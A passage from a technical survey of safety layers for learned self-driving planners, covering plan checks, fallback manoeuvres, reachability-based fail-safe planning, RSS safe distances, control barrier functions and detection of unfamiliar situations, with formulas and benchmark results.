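Vitelli and colleagues show the safety layer failing in one simulated scene. The network's last accepted plan had brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, which was allowed because the tests didn't limit how close the car could get to a lane boundary. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the layer switched to a fallback trajectory, but that trajectory no longer left a comfortable distance to the vehicle.

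Each plan met the rules when the layer tested it. The rules covered only whether the plan was safe if the prediction was right, not what the car could still do if the prediction was wrong. A wider margin at the dividing line would have helped in this scene, but it would also have made the layer reject more plans on narrow streets.

### Mosaic and PDM-Closed

SafetyNet's fallback only has to get the car through a few bad moments. Mosaic, Le Large and colleagues' system, instead runs two complete planners all the time, so when one plan fails the test, another good one is usually available. The planners are FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rule-based processing of its output, and PDM-Closed.

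PDM-Closed generates 15 plans and chooses between them. It searches the map for a sequence of lane centre lines to follow, then combines five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centre line, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right. The Intelligent Driver Model supplies the acceleration for each plan. PDM-Closed then simulates how the car would follow each plan, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, and selects the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

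Both planners normally contain their own emergency check. If they predict an at-fault collision within two seconds and the car is moving at less than 5 m/s, they brake at 4.05 m/s². Le Large and colleagues switched these checks off and added one shared check after both planners. It also covers the next two seconds but works at every speed. If neither plan passes, the car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

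Two seconds is a short time, but with hard braking it is enough for a stationary obstacle. A car at speed $v$ that would hit the obstacle in two seconds is $2v$ metres away from it and needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop when braking at $b$. It can therefore stop in time if

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}\le 2v,\qquad\text{that is, } v\le 4b.$$

With $b=8$ m/s², this holds up to 32 m/s, or 115 km/h. With 4.05 m/s², it holds only up to 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. Any delay before braking lowers both speeds. The calculation also assumes that the prediction included the obstacle from the start, which is not true of a car that unexpectedly turns across the road.

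When both plans pass, a score decides between them:

$$S=S_{\text{coll}}\,S_{\text{driv}}\,S_{\text{dir}}\,G_{\text{prog}}\;\frac{5S_{\text{prog}}+7S_{\text{ttc}}+2S_{\text{comf}}}{14}.$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The first three measure overlap with other road users, the share of the plan inside the drivable area, and driving against traffic. $G_{\text{prog}}$ lowers the score of plans that hardly move. The fraction averages progress, time to collision and comfort. As in nuPlan's own score, a zero in any of the first three terms makes the total zero, but smaller faults have a limited effect. For example, if a plan is predicted to overlap another vehicle by 5% of the ego vehicle's area three seconds ahead, it passes the two-second check and its score drops by only about 5%.

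### What the check and the choice each contribute

Le Large and colleagues ran several versions on the 1,118 Val14 scenarios with reactive traffic:

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\* with its own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
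| FlowDrive\* with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic: both planners, shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The check reduced collisions from 40 to 16. But nobody would deploy either planner without a check, so the fall from 25 to 16 is a better measure of what Mosaic adds to existing practice. Unlike the original checks, the shared check works at all speeds, and it also brakes harder. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

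Adding a second planner did not meaningfully reduce collisions. With the same check, either planner alone had 15 or 17 collisions, compared with Mosaic's 16. The second planner did improve the driving in other ways, and reduced the number of scenarios with a score of zero to 17. It also made emergency stops rare. PDM-Closed failed the check on 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive\* on 0.37%, but both failed on only 0.12%. The 0.12% rate isn't comparable with SafetyNet's 7.9% intervention rate, because SafetyNet also rejected plans for discomfort and broken traffic rules, while Mosaic's check covers only collisions.

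Ten of the 16 remaining collisions come from the benchmark faults described earlier. In two more, the other vehicle caused the collision, but it was counted as the ego vehicle's fault under nuPlan's geometric rule. Only four result from limits of the layer, which assumes constant velocity and is affected by noise in the perception data. The first ten were unavoidable and probably also occurred without the check. If so, the check reduced avoidable collisions from 30 to 6.

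### The emergency stop

Mosaic's emergency stop is the only manoeuvre that does not have to pass the check. If it had to, the system could reject every option and leave the car without a command. The stop's original braking rate of 4.05 m/s² is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking, and Le Large and colleagues considered it too gentle for a last resort.

The emergency manoeuvre is also simple. The car brakes in a straight line, which makes it easy to predict but takes it off its path on a bend. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 14 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 80 metres, it would drift 1.2 metres from the lane's path in that distance, enough for an ordinary car to cross the line. In a right-hand bend, that could put it into the oncoming lane. Hard braking can also surprise the driver behind, and a count of at-fault collisions would normally leave out a crash in which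 that driver hits the back of the car. An emergency stop is therefore reasonable for the 0.12% of steps on which both planners fail, but a layer that used it routinely would create new risks.

### Why construction zones stay near 18

On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\*, the better of its two planners. Le Large and colleagues give these scores by type of scenario:

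| Scenario type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive\* | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Overtake a parked vehicle | 9.2 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Pass crashed cars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| Edge past a parked vehicle | 73.8 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.6 | 78.4 | 86.2 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62.3 | 68.0 | 65.1 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61.2 | 41.0 | 62.0 |
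| Lane change, dense traffic | 61.7 | 38.6 | 63.0 |

In the scenarios with crashed cars, both planners scored zero by themselves, but by switching between them the car apparently got past in about three scenarios out of ten. This was possible because each planner failed somewhere in every scenario, but not necessarily at the same point as the other.

More than half of Mosaic's overall gain over FlowDrive\* comes from lane changes in medium and dense traffic, but this doesn't show that Mosaic is better at changing lanes. In the original interPlan tests, Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed never reached the target lane, yet it scored 62 on these scenarios by driving safely in the wrong one. Mosaic's scores there are almost identical, so it may also have stayed in the wrong lane.

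Mosaic gained nothing in construction zones. A car that gets stuck scores zero, so a score of 18 is roughly what a planner gets for two good drives out of ten. PDM-Closed can shift by 1 metre within its lane to pass the easiest obstacles, but it can't change lanes to pass the others. FlowDrive\* did no better. Checking the plans and choosing the higher-scoring one doesn't help if both planners propose staying in a blocked lane.

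Hallgarten and colleagues provide direct evidence that the missing alternatives are the problem. They had a language model choose once a second between following the lane, merging left or right, overtaking, and waiting, and PDM-Closed then planned the chosen behaviour in detail. The score for construction zones rose from 18 to between 27 and 52, depending on the language model. But the language model also has to choose well. With the model that reached 52, the score for edging past parked vehicles fell from 74 to 25, which brought the overall score slightly below that of PDM-Closed alone.

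*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan et al., 2026) extends PDM-Closed with RAD, a planner that uses no language model. PDM-Closed chooses its route along the lanes once, at the start, and keeps it even if it becomes blocked. RAD searches for a new route at every step. It also proposes plans along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and adds typical manoeuvres taken from recorded drives. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side of the road and for leaving the drivable area.

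These changes raised the interPlan score from 42 to 72, and adding a learned planner's plans raised it to 74. Not all of the 30-point gain comes from having more proposals, because RAD also changes the scoring, and Ghosh and colleagues designed it to do exactly what interPlan tests. Still, a rule-based planner with enough proposals scored far higher than Mosaic, which combines two strong planners but scored 54.1 because it had too few proposals to choose from.

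### Searching for a recovery manoeuvre

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a safety layer that searches a library of 15 recovery manoeuvres only if no proposal from the driving network passes the check. The manoeuvres include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle, and making a three-point turn.

The search works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the front-camera images, the reasons for the rejection and the list of available manoeuvres, and chooses one.
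2. The program generates several versions of it, with different speeds and sideways distances, and checks each version.
3. If at least one version passes, the car drives the one with the best score.
4. If none passes, the language model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to a fixed number of attempts. After that, the car brakes.

The check combines strict conditions with a weighted average. A predicted collision within a set time, or a plan that ends off the road, gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is at most

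$$\frac{5\,S_{\text{ttc}}+5\,S_{\text{prog}}+2\,S_{\text{lane}}}{12},$$

where the terms stand for time to collision, progress and closeness to a lane centre. A plan needs at least 0.43. Since $5/12\approx0.417$, a plan that scores 0 on any two of these terms always fails, while a plan that scores 0 on only one may pass. A stationary car in its lane can therefore pass with a score of $7/12$, although it makes no progress.

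The layer was tested on Fail2Drive around SparseDriveV2, a network that plans from six cameras. The figures cover both familiar and shifted routes.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the check, braking if nothing passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object detections as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

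The check alone prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate. As with SafetyNet, the car became passive. It stopped instead of crashing and then often failed to finish the route. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but nearly tripled the number of collisions compared with braking alone. That is a good trade-off on a benchmark, but the operator of a real vehicle might well prefer braking alone, with 0.050 collisions per route, and send help to the cars that get stuck.

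The strictness of the check is a similar choice. In a test on 34 routes, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions but increased the number of routes that ran out of time from 2 to 12. The evidence for exactly 0.43 is weaker, because it led to two collisions while the neighbouring values of 0.40 and 0.45 led to four and five, and differences that small could be due to chance.

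The safety layer helped most in unfamiliar situations. SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 52.7% to 81.0% on the shifted routes and from 74.0% to 85.7% on the familiar ones. In one example, the layer stopped the car at a wall with a picture of a road on it, waited until the wall was gone and drove on. It could do this because it has its own object detector, which uses LiDAR and radar as well as a camera. For these tests, the detector had extra training on pedestrians and stationary obstacles in CARLA, and the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

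The layer is also much too slow for a moving car. The language model took a median of 4.7 seconds per request, during which the simulator was paused. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 47 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* notes that a real vehicle would therefore need a separate, fast safety controller that runs while the language model works. A wait of several seconds matters much less once the car has stopped safely behind an obstacle.

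### Replacing or repairing

Replacing a plan takes less computation than repairing one, and the time is easier to predict. Mosaic needed 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, or about 13 milliseconds per step, to run two planners, check the plans and score them. It always compares the same small number of plans, so, unlike an optimiser, it can't fail to converge. The check also works the same way for any planner.

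Rejecting a plan is also easier to trace than adjusting it with an optimiser. A safety layer that rejects a plan can record which rule the plan broke and when, which is how Vitelli and colleagues discovered that their network misjudged buses. When an optimiser changes a plan, the reason is spread over forty time steps and several weighted costs.

The main disadvantage of replacing the plan is that a small fault can cause a large change. Suppose the rules require half a metre of clearance from a parked van, and the network's plan leaves 45 centimetres. An optimiser would shift the path by 5 centimetres. A layer that can only switch to plans that follow the lane would discard the whole manoeuvre and stop the car behind the van. If the van's estimated position then moved 5 centimetres away from the path, the network's next plan would pass the check and the car would set off again.

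Such switching also occurs in practice. The language-model planner of Hallgarten and colleagues often alternated between overtaking and waiting, and ended up stuck behind the obstacle. Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better of its two planners in four of Val14's 14 scenario types, because it occasionally switched to the weaker one. Engineers could reduce this by requiring a new plan to be clearly better before the car changes to it. They shouldn't apply this requirement when the current plan fails the collision check.

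*AutoAgent0* directly compares its method with plan repair on 160 routes, with one run each. AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 63.8% to 83.8%, while an optimiser that could only adjust the speed lowered it to 48.8% and one that could also steer lowered it to 56.3%. In one example, the speed optimiser braked for an obstacle and stayed there until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 drove around it. The comparison is only weak evidence against repair in general, because AutoAgent0's developers implemented the competing methods themselves and neither optimiser had a library of manoeuvres to start from. AutoAgent0's advantage probably comes more from having a wider range of alternatives than from replacing the plan instead of repairing it.

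## Guaranteeing that a safe manoeuvre remains available

A plan can avoid every collision up to its last point and still leave the vehicle in a position where it can't avoid the next one. For example, a three-second plan to overtake a lorry may end with the car beside the lorry and an oncoming car so close that there is no time to finish overtaking or drop back. A check that covers only those three seconds would pass this plan. Such a position is called an inevitable collision state (Pek and Althoff, 2021, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*). Replanning often diverts the car before it reaches such a position, because each new plan extends further ahead, but the next plan isn't guaranteed to find a way out.

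### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

A planner has recursive feasibility if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step, and therefore at every later step. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) achieves this by accepting a plan only if it can be followed by a manoeuvre that stops the vehicle at a safe location. The verification covers both the plan and the stopping manoeuvre, and allows for everything that other road users could lawfully do in the meantime.

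Let $E_k(t)$ be the space that the ego vehicle could occupy at time $t$ if it follows the plan and stop verified at step $k$. Let $O_k(t)$ be the space that anyone else could occupy at that time, as calculated at step $k$. The plan passes if

$$E_k(t)\cap O_k(t)=\varnothing\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_k.$$

The proof that a safe plan always exists is an induction:

1. The vehicle starts with a verified plan, for example because it is parked.
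2. At step $k+1$, the planner proposes a new plan with its own stop at the end. If this passes the check, the vehicle follows it.
3. If it fails, or if no plan arrives in time, the vehicle stays on the plan from step $k$. That plan is still safe, because $O_k$ already allowed for whatever the others have done since.

Either way, the vehicle has a verified plan at step $k+1$, and the same argument applies at each later step. In normal driving, the vehicle never carries out the planned stop, because a new plan replaces the old one first. It brakes to a standstill only if the planner fails several times in a row.

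A failed search is therefore harmless here, whereas PILOT's guarantee holds only when its optimiser converges. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff also store the last verified plan in a separate memory, so that the car can follow it if the main computer breaks down.

The guarantee is that the vehicle won't cause a collision. Another driver could still hit it while it is stopped in a traffic jam. The stopping place also matters, because a car stopped on a level crossing isn't safe.

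### Everything that others could lawfully do

The difficult part is calculating $O_k$. Other drivers' intentions are unknown, so Althoff and Dolan replace the prediction of what a road user will do with a set of everything it could do. If $X_0$ contains all the states that a road user might be in now, given measurement errors, and $U$ contains all the accelerations and steering movements available to it, its reachable set at time $t$ is

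$$R(t)=\{x(t):\ x(0)\in X_0,\ \dot x=f(x,u),\ u(s)\in U \text{ for } 0\le s\le t\}.$$

The function $f$ describes how the road user moves. Adding the road user's length and width to the positions it could reach gives the space it could occupy.

These sets grow quickly. Take a car that is driving at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the limit that Pek and colleagues use for vehicles. Without reversing, its centre could be anywhere in a stretch of road of this length:

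| Time from now | No speed limit | Speed limit of 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 7 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 22 m |
| 4 s | 98 m | 52 m |

The last column shows why Pek and colleagues assume lawful driving. They assume that other vehicles stop accelerating once they reach a set speed, don't drive backwards in a lane, and don't enter a lane meant for the opposite direction. When a road user breaks one of these rules, the program drops that rule for that road user and calculates a larger set.

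The ego vehicle needs its own set because wind, bumps, sensor noise and tyre grip make it deviate from its plan. Althoff and Dolan calculate the possible deviation for each plan instead of using a simpler fixed margin. They point out that the deviation can exceed a metre in a hard evasive manoeuvre, while a margin of even less than a metre would stop a slow car from passing through a narrow gap that it could easily fit through.

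With these sets, the method of Pek and Althoff works as follows:

1. An ordinary planner, which could be a network, proposes a comfortable plan based on the most likely behaviour of others.
2. The program finds the latest point on this plan from which the car could still escape, whatever the others lawfully do. Pek and Althoff call the time until this point the time-to-react.
3. From there, an optimiser plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
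4. If the safe part of the plan and the fail-safe trajectory together pass the check, the car may drive them.

The optimiser plans speed and sideways position separately, which makes each problem convex, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. However, planning them separately can produce manoeuvres that a car couldn't drive when braking and steering interact strongly, so Pek and Althoff use this method only for simple evasive manoeuvres. If the optimiser misses a possible escape, the car can still follow its previous fail-safe trajectory, so the ride is less comfortable but still safe.

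### How fail-safe planning has performed

Pek and colleagues work through two scenarios. In the first, the ego vehicle drives at 23 m/s on a motorway, and a slower car in the next lane, just under 8 metres ahead, could cut in at any moment. The fail-safe trajectory swerves onto the hard shoulder. In the second, a pedestrian walks into the road against a red light about 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is travelling at 13.8 m/s and avoids the collision. The calculations took 16 and 14 milliseconds on a modest 1.4 GHz processor, fast enough for ten or more plans a second. These two hand-picked scenarios show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how often it would have to intervene.

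In later, larger tests, Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) used a simulation built from recordings of an automated car's test drives in the city. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the layer looked three to six seconds ahead, prevented accidents, and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies without making its normal driving worse, but the announcement gives no collision or intervention rates. Pek and Althoff also tested their version on a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration commands in place of a sensible plan, which is a good test because the layer is supposed to work with any planner. They conclude from recorded urban traffic that the method could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. All of this evidence comes from the method's developers, and recorded traffic can't show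 how other drivers would respond to the interventions.

### A minimum distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the calculation of sets with formulas for safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot avoid one that swerves into it. RSS therefore defines what a careful driver must do to avoid causing a collision, which includes allowing for other people's reasonable mistakes.

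For a car following another in the same lane, the worst reasonable case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$. The rear car doesn't react for a response time $\rho$, during which it may even accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more. The minimum safe gap between the bumpers is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\},$$

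where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=5+0.25+\frac{11^2}{8}-\frac{10^2}{16}=5+0.25+15.125-6.25=14.125\text{ m}.$$

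The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 20.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 22.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 9.1 m |
| Slippery road: both cars brake half as hard | 23.0 m |

When the gap becomes smaller than $d_{\min}$, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may wait for the full response time, but must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is too small. The safety proof is another induction. At the moment the gap stops being safe, it is still just large enough for the rear car to stop behind the front car. The response therefore ends without a collision, either at a safe gap or at a standstill,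 and the same argument applies the next time. The safe distance thus keeps a safe stop available, as the verified stop does in Althoff and Dolan's method.

Cars that drive towards each other need room for both to stop. At 10 m/s each, with the same response time and both braking at 4 m/s², they need 40.75 metres. RSS requires harder braking from a car on the wrong side of the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies parts of RSS, treats the two directions as separate cases and assumes that a car must stop and change gear before it can reverse direction.

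RSS takes little computation because a car can consider every other road user separately. Each one limits how much the car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. This works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

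Pek and Althoff argue that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules. They also object that it lacks a formal specification for checking trajectories while driving. Their own method also relies on acceleration limits and lawful behaviour, so the first criticism partly applies to it too, but its prediction can stop assuming a rule is followed once someone has broken it.

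### Limiting how fast a margin may shrink

A control barrier function expresses safety as a margin $h(x)$, which is positive when state $x$ is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The method controls how fast the margin may shrink. For a vehicle that moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control, the condition, as Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, state it, is

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

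The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. For $h$ to qualify as a barrier function, every safe state must have at least one available control that satisfies the condition. A vehicle that starts safe and always chooses such a control then remains safe.

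At each step, a small optimisation finds the permitted control closest to the one that the planner wanted:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{plan}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above.}$$

Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at speed $v$ and can reliably brake at 4 m/s². A natural margin is the free distance $d$ minus the stopping distance, $h=d-v^2/8$. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

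$$a\le4\left(\frac{2h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 12.5 metres, and the limit tightens as the van gets closer:

| Free distance | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 16 m | 3.5 m | −1.2 m/s² |
| 13.5 m | 1 m | −3.2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

If the network plans to keep a constant speed, the filter leaves the plan unchanged at 22.5 metres and requires gentle braking at 16 metres. It never requires braking harder than 4 m/s², because the margin already includes the stopping distance. If the margin were only the distance to the van, the filter with the same $\alpha$ would allow 10 m/s at 5 metres, where no car could stop in time.

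### A barrier function inside a diffusion planner

PC-Diffuser applies this idea to the Diffusion Planner. Ku and Lyu correct the trajectory at every denoising step instead of only at the end:

1. The network estimates the finished trajectories of the ego vehicle and its neighbours.
2. A controller works out the steering and acceleration that a car would need to follow the ego trajectory.
3. The filter keeps the steering and changes only the speed, choosing the value closest to the plan that satisfies the barrier condition for every road user that comes close.
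4. The program adds noise to the corrected trajectory, and the network continues from there.

Keeping the steering fixed prevents the filter from avoiding one collision by swerving towards another. The margin is the distance between two capsules, which fit long, narrow cars well. Measuring between the cars' centres would be simpler, but the minimum distance would have to be at least 4.5 metres to keep two cars of that length from touching bumper to bumper, and they could not then drive side by side in 3.5-metre lanes.

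Ku and Lyu tested several safety methods on the 68 Val14 scenarios in which the Diffusion Planner collides. They scored the results on nuPlan's scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance away from other road users | 74% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 79–89% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Optimiser with barrier constraints, free to steer | 79% | 0.10 |
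| PC-Diffuser, correction at the last step only | 17% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |

SafeDiffuser also uses barrier functions, but it limits how the trajectory changes from one denoising step to the next, which doesn't make the finished trajectory safe to drive. In one scene, the optimiser that was free to steer avoided oncoming cars by entering the oncoming lane.

The first row shows 100% because the set contains only scenarios in which the base planner failed. Such a set can't show collisions that a filter causes elsewhere, so the results on all of Val14 are more important. There, PC-Diffuser scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the Diffusion Planner alone. On Test14-hard, a selection of 280 difficult scenarios, it scored 0.78 and the Diffusion Planner 0.69. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes crowd the ego vehicle from all sides.

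The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest, because the proof that a permitted speed always exists assumes that the car can choose a speed of zero and that this keeps the margin constant. That is true beside a parked van, but if another car drives towards the ego vehicle, the margin shrinks even when the ego vehicle stands still. The speed optimisation also has no braking limit, so it could require a drop from 10 m/s to zero in a tenth of a second. In practice, the filter includes slack variables, which let it violate the condition when the condition can't be met.

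PC-Diffuser also produces only two plans a second, one fifth of the original planner's rate, so a car at 10 m/s travels 5 metres between plans. Correcting only the last step takes 1.5 times as long as the original planner and still avoids most of the collisions, so it is the more realistic option for a vehicle today.

### Road users that the car cannot yet see

All these methods need to know where the other road users are, but some are hidden. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions that Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024, in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV had blocked the view of a car or cyclist. The paper's planner extends reachable sets to road users that might be hidden, by calculating where they could go from any space that the sensors can't see.

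The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions. First, the car must avoid the predicted movements of visible road users, assuming that nobody emerges from a hidden area. Second, at the end of each branch segment, there must be a fallback that avoids every position any road user, seen or unseen, could reach. The planner then chooses the remaining branch that scores best. If none remains, the car carries out the fallback from the previous step, as in Althoff and Dolan's induction.

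The test was a simulated drive over a hilltop. The car wanted to travel at 15 m/s, but near the crest it could see only 15 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from about 11 m/s. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners, with and without a stationary car behind the crest:

- The planner that ignored hidden road users kept its speed and couldn't stop in time.
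- The same planner with a safety filter stopped in time. But when the road was empty, the filter still triggered emergency braking, after which the car accelerated hard until the filter stopped it again.
- The new planner slowed down early and smoothly. It stopped in time for the hidden car and needed no intervention from the filter.

The second result matters for any safety layer because a filter can keep a car safe even when the planner does not account for it, but the ride will be unpleasant for the passengers and for the driver behind. The experiment covers one lane and one hill, so it demonstrates the principle but does not show how often the method would prevent collisions in traffic.

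### Whether worst-case sets freeze the vehicle

If a car must avoid everywhere that others could go, it may soon have nowhere to drive. After four seconds, the car in the example above could be anywhere on 52 metres of road, even if it kept to the speed limit. Pek and Althoff acknowledge that methods based on reachable sets can reject many harmless plans for this reason.

Their main answer is to assume the worst case only for the fail-safe trajectory. The car follows a long, comfortable plan based on likely behaviour, and the sets only need to leave room for a short escape from that plan. A plan that can't be verified as safe over its full length can often be verified as the car drives, because new measurements rule out much of what other road users might have done. Starting the escape as late as possible also avoids unnecessary interventions, but Nyberg and colleagues' filter brakes hard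 because it intervenes at the last moment. Planning with the filter in mind avoids the hard braking but requires checking many possible futures.

The size of the sets also depends on what the engineers consider reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits in RSS. If a car had to assume that the one ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They also accept that a careful driver may make others adjust, since a car that merged only into gaps where nobody had to slow down would block traffic.

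Another response is to ignore road users that pose no threat. When Ku and Lyu made PC-Diffuser more cautious by having it consider all neighbours instead of only those that came close, its score on the collision scenarios fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and its collision rate rose slightly, from 10.3% to 11.8%.

These replies work best when the car has room to stop. Merging into dense traffic remains difficult because the driver behind may lawfully keep going, and a plan that guarantees safety can't depend on that driver making room. Human drivers merge by assuming the other driver will make room, and they accept the small risk of being wrong.

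### Which assumptions a novel situation can break

Each guarantee holds only under assumptions about the scene, the other road users and the road surface:

| Method | Scene | Other road users | Road and vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe planning | Sensors detect everyone relevant, with bounded errors | Bounded acceleration; lawful until they break a rule | Grip and disturbances stay within bounds |
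| RSS, following a car | Exact gap and speeds | Front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't reverse | Car can always brake at $b_{\min}$ |
| PC-Diffuser | Exact positions | They follow the network's predictions | Car can reach the speed that the filter chooses |
| Occlusion-aware planning | Perfect perception of everything in view; known road shape | Speed from 0 to 20 m/s, acceleration from −8 to 3 m/s² | Car can always brake at 5 m/s² |

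A new city breaks few of these if the map and the traffic rules are right. Fail-safe planning, RSS and the occlusion-aware planner don't learn their limits from recorded drives, so streets where the network performs poorly needn't weaken them. PC-Diffuser is more vulnerable because the same network produces both the plan and the predictions of other road users, and an unfamiliar scene may make both wrong at once.

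Other road users can exceed the limits assumed for them. In their test, Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A child who breaks into a run at 2 m/s² would be 2.8 metres beyond the calculated set after two seconds. A car that crashes into a wall stops far more abruptly than it could by braking, and a car following at the 14.1 metres from the RSS example could hit it at about 7 m/s. Dropping a rule that a road user has broken enlarges the set for the next plan, but it doesn't make a fallback that relied on the rule safe.

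Road grip is hard to know before the car brakes. On the slippery road in the RSS table, a car that still kept a 14.1-metre gap could hit the car ahead at about 6 m/s. Althoff and Dolan treat grip as an uncertain quantity within a range. This covers the problem only if the range includes the grip of ice, but a range that wide makes the car drive as though the road were always icy. They also let engineers choose bounds that hold with a probability such as 99.999%, but the guarantee then holds only with that probability.

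Undetected objects, such as the wall with a picture of a road on it, are the most serious problem, because none of these methods protects against them, and neither does a rule check or PILOT's optimiser. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible area as if it were hidden, which would help with objects near the edge of the car's view but not with a wall in the middle of it.

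## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A plan check can't catch an obstacle that is missing from its description of the scene, such as the wall with a picture of a road on it. A detector of unfamiliar situations instead measures how much the current input, or the network's response to it, differs from the training data. It can therefore warn that the safety layer's own inputs may be wrong, even when every plan has passed the check.

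A detector can also raise an alarm earlier than a plan check, because it can react to unfamiliar surroundings before the network produces a bad plan. The car can then slow down, keep larger margins or call for help. Slowing from 10 to 8 m/s shortens the braking distance by 36%.

The detector has to use the camera image or other sensor data to catch the wall. If it uses only the list of detected objects, it will miss the wall just as the plan check does, because in that list a road with an undetected wall looks like an ordinary empty road.

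Even a good detector of unfamiliar situations misses some of the situations in which a network fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network built to detect traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the network was designed for, and a rare European sign may have too few training images. Comparison with the training data could reveal both problems, but it can't reveal that the network failed to learn a sign that appeared often in training.

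### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

One sign of an unfamiliar situation is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on the recordings, but their answers can differ in other situations. If network $k$ gives a plan the score $s_k$, the variance of $s_1,\dots,s_K$ measures the disagreement. Running $K$ networks takes about $K$ times as much computation. The networks can also all make the same mistake. For example, if no recording contains a fully blocked road, they may all plan to continue at full speed.

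Another signal is distance from the training data in the network's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute from the input. Engineers store the feature vectors $e_i$ of many training moments and compare the current vector $e$ with them:

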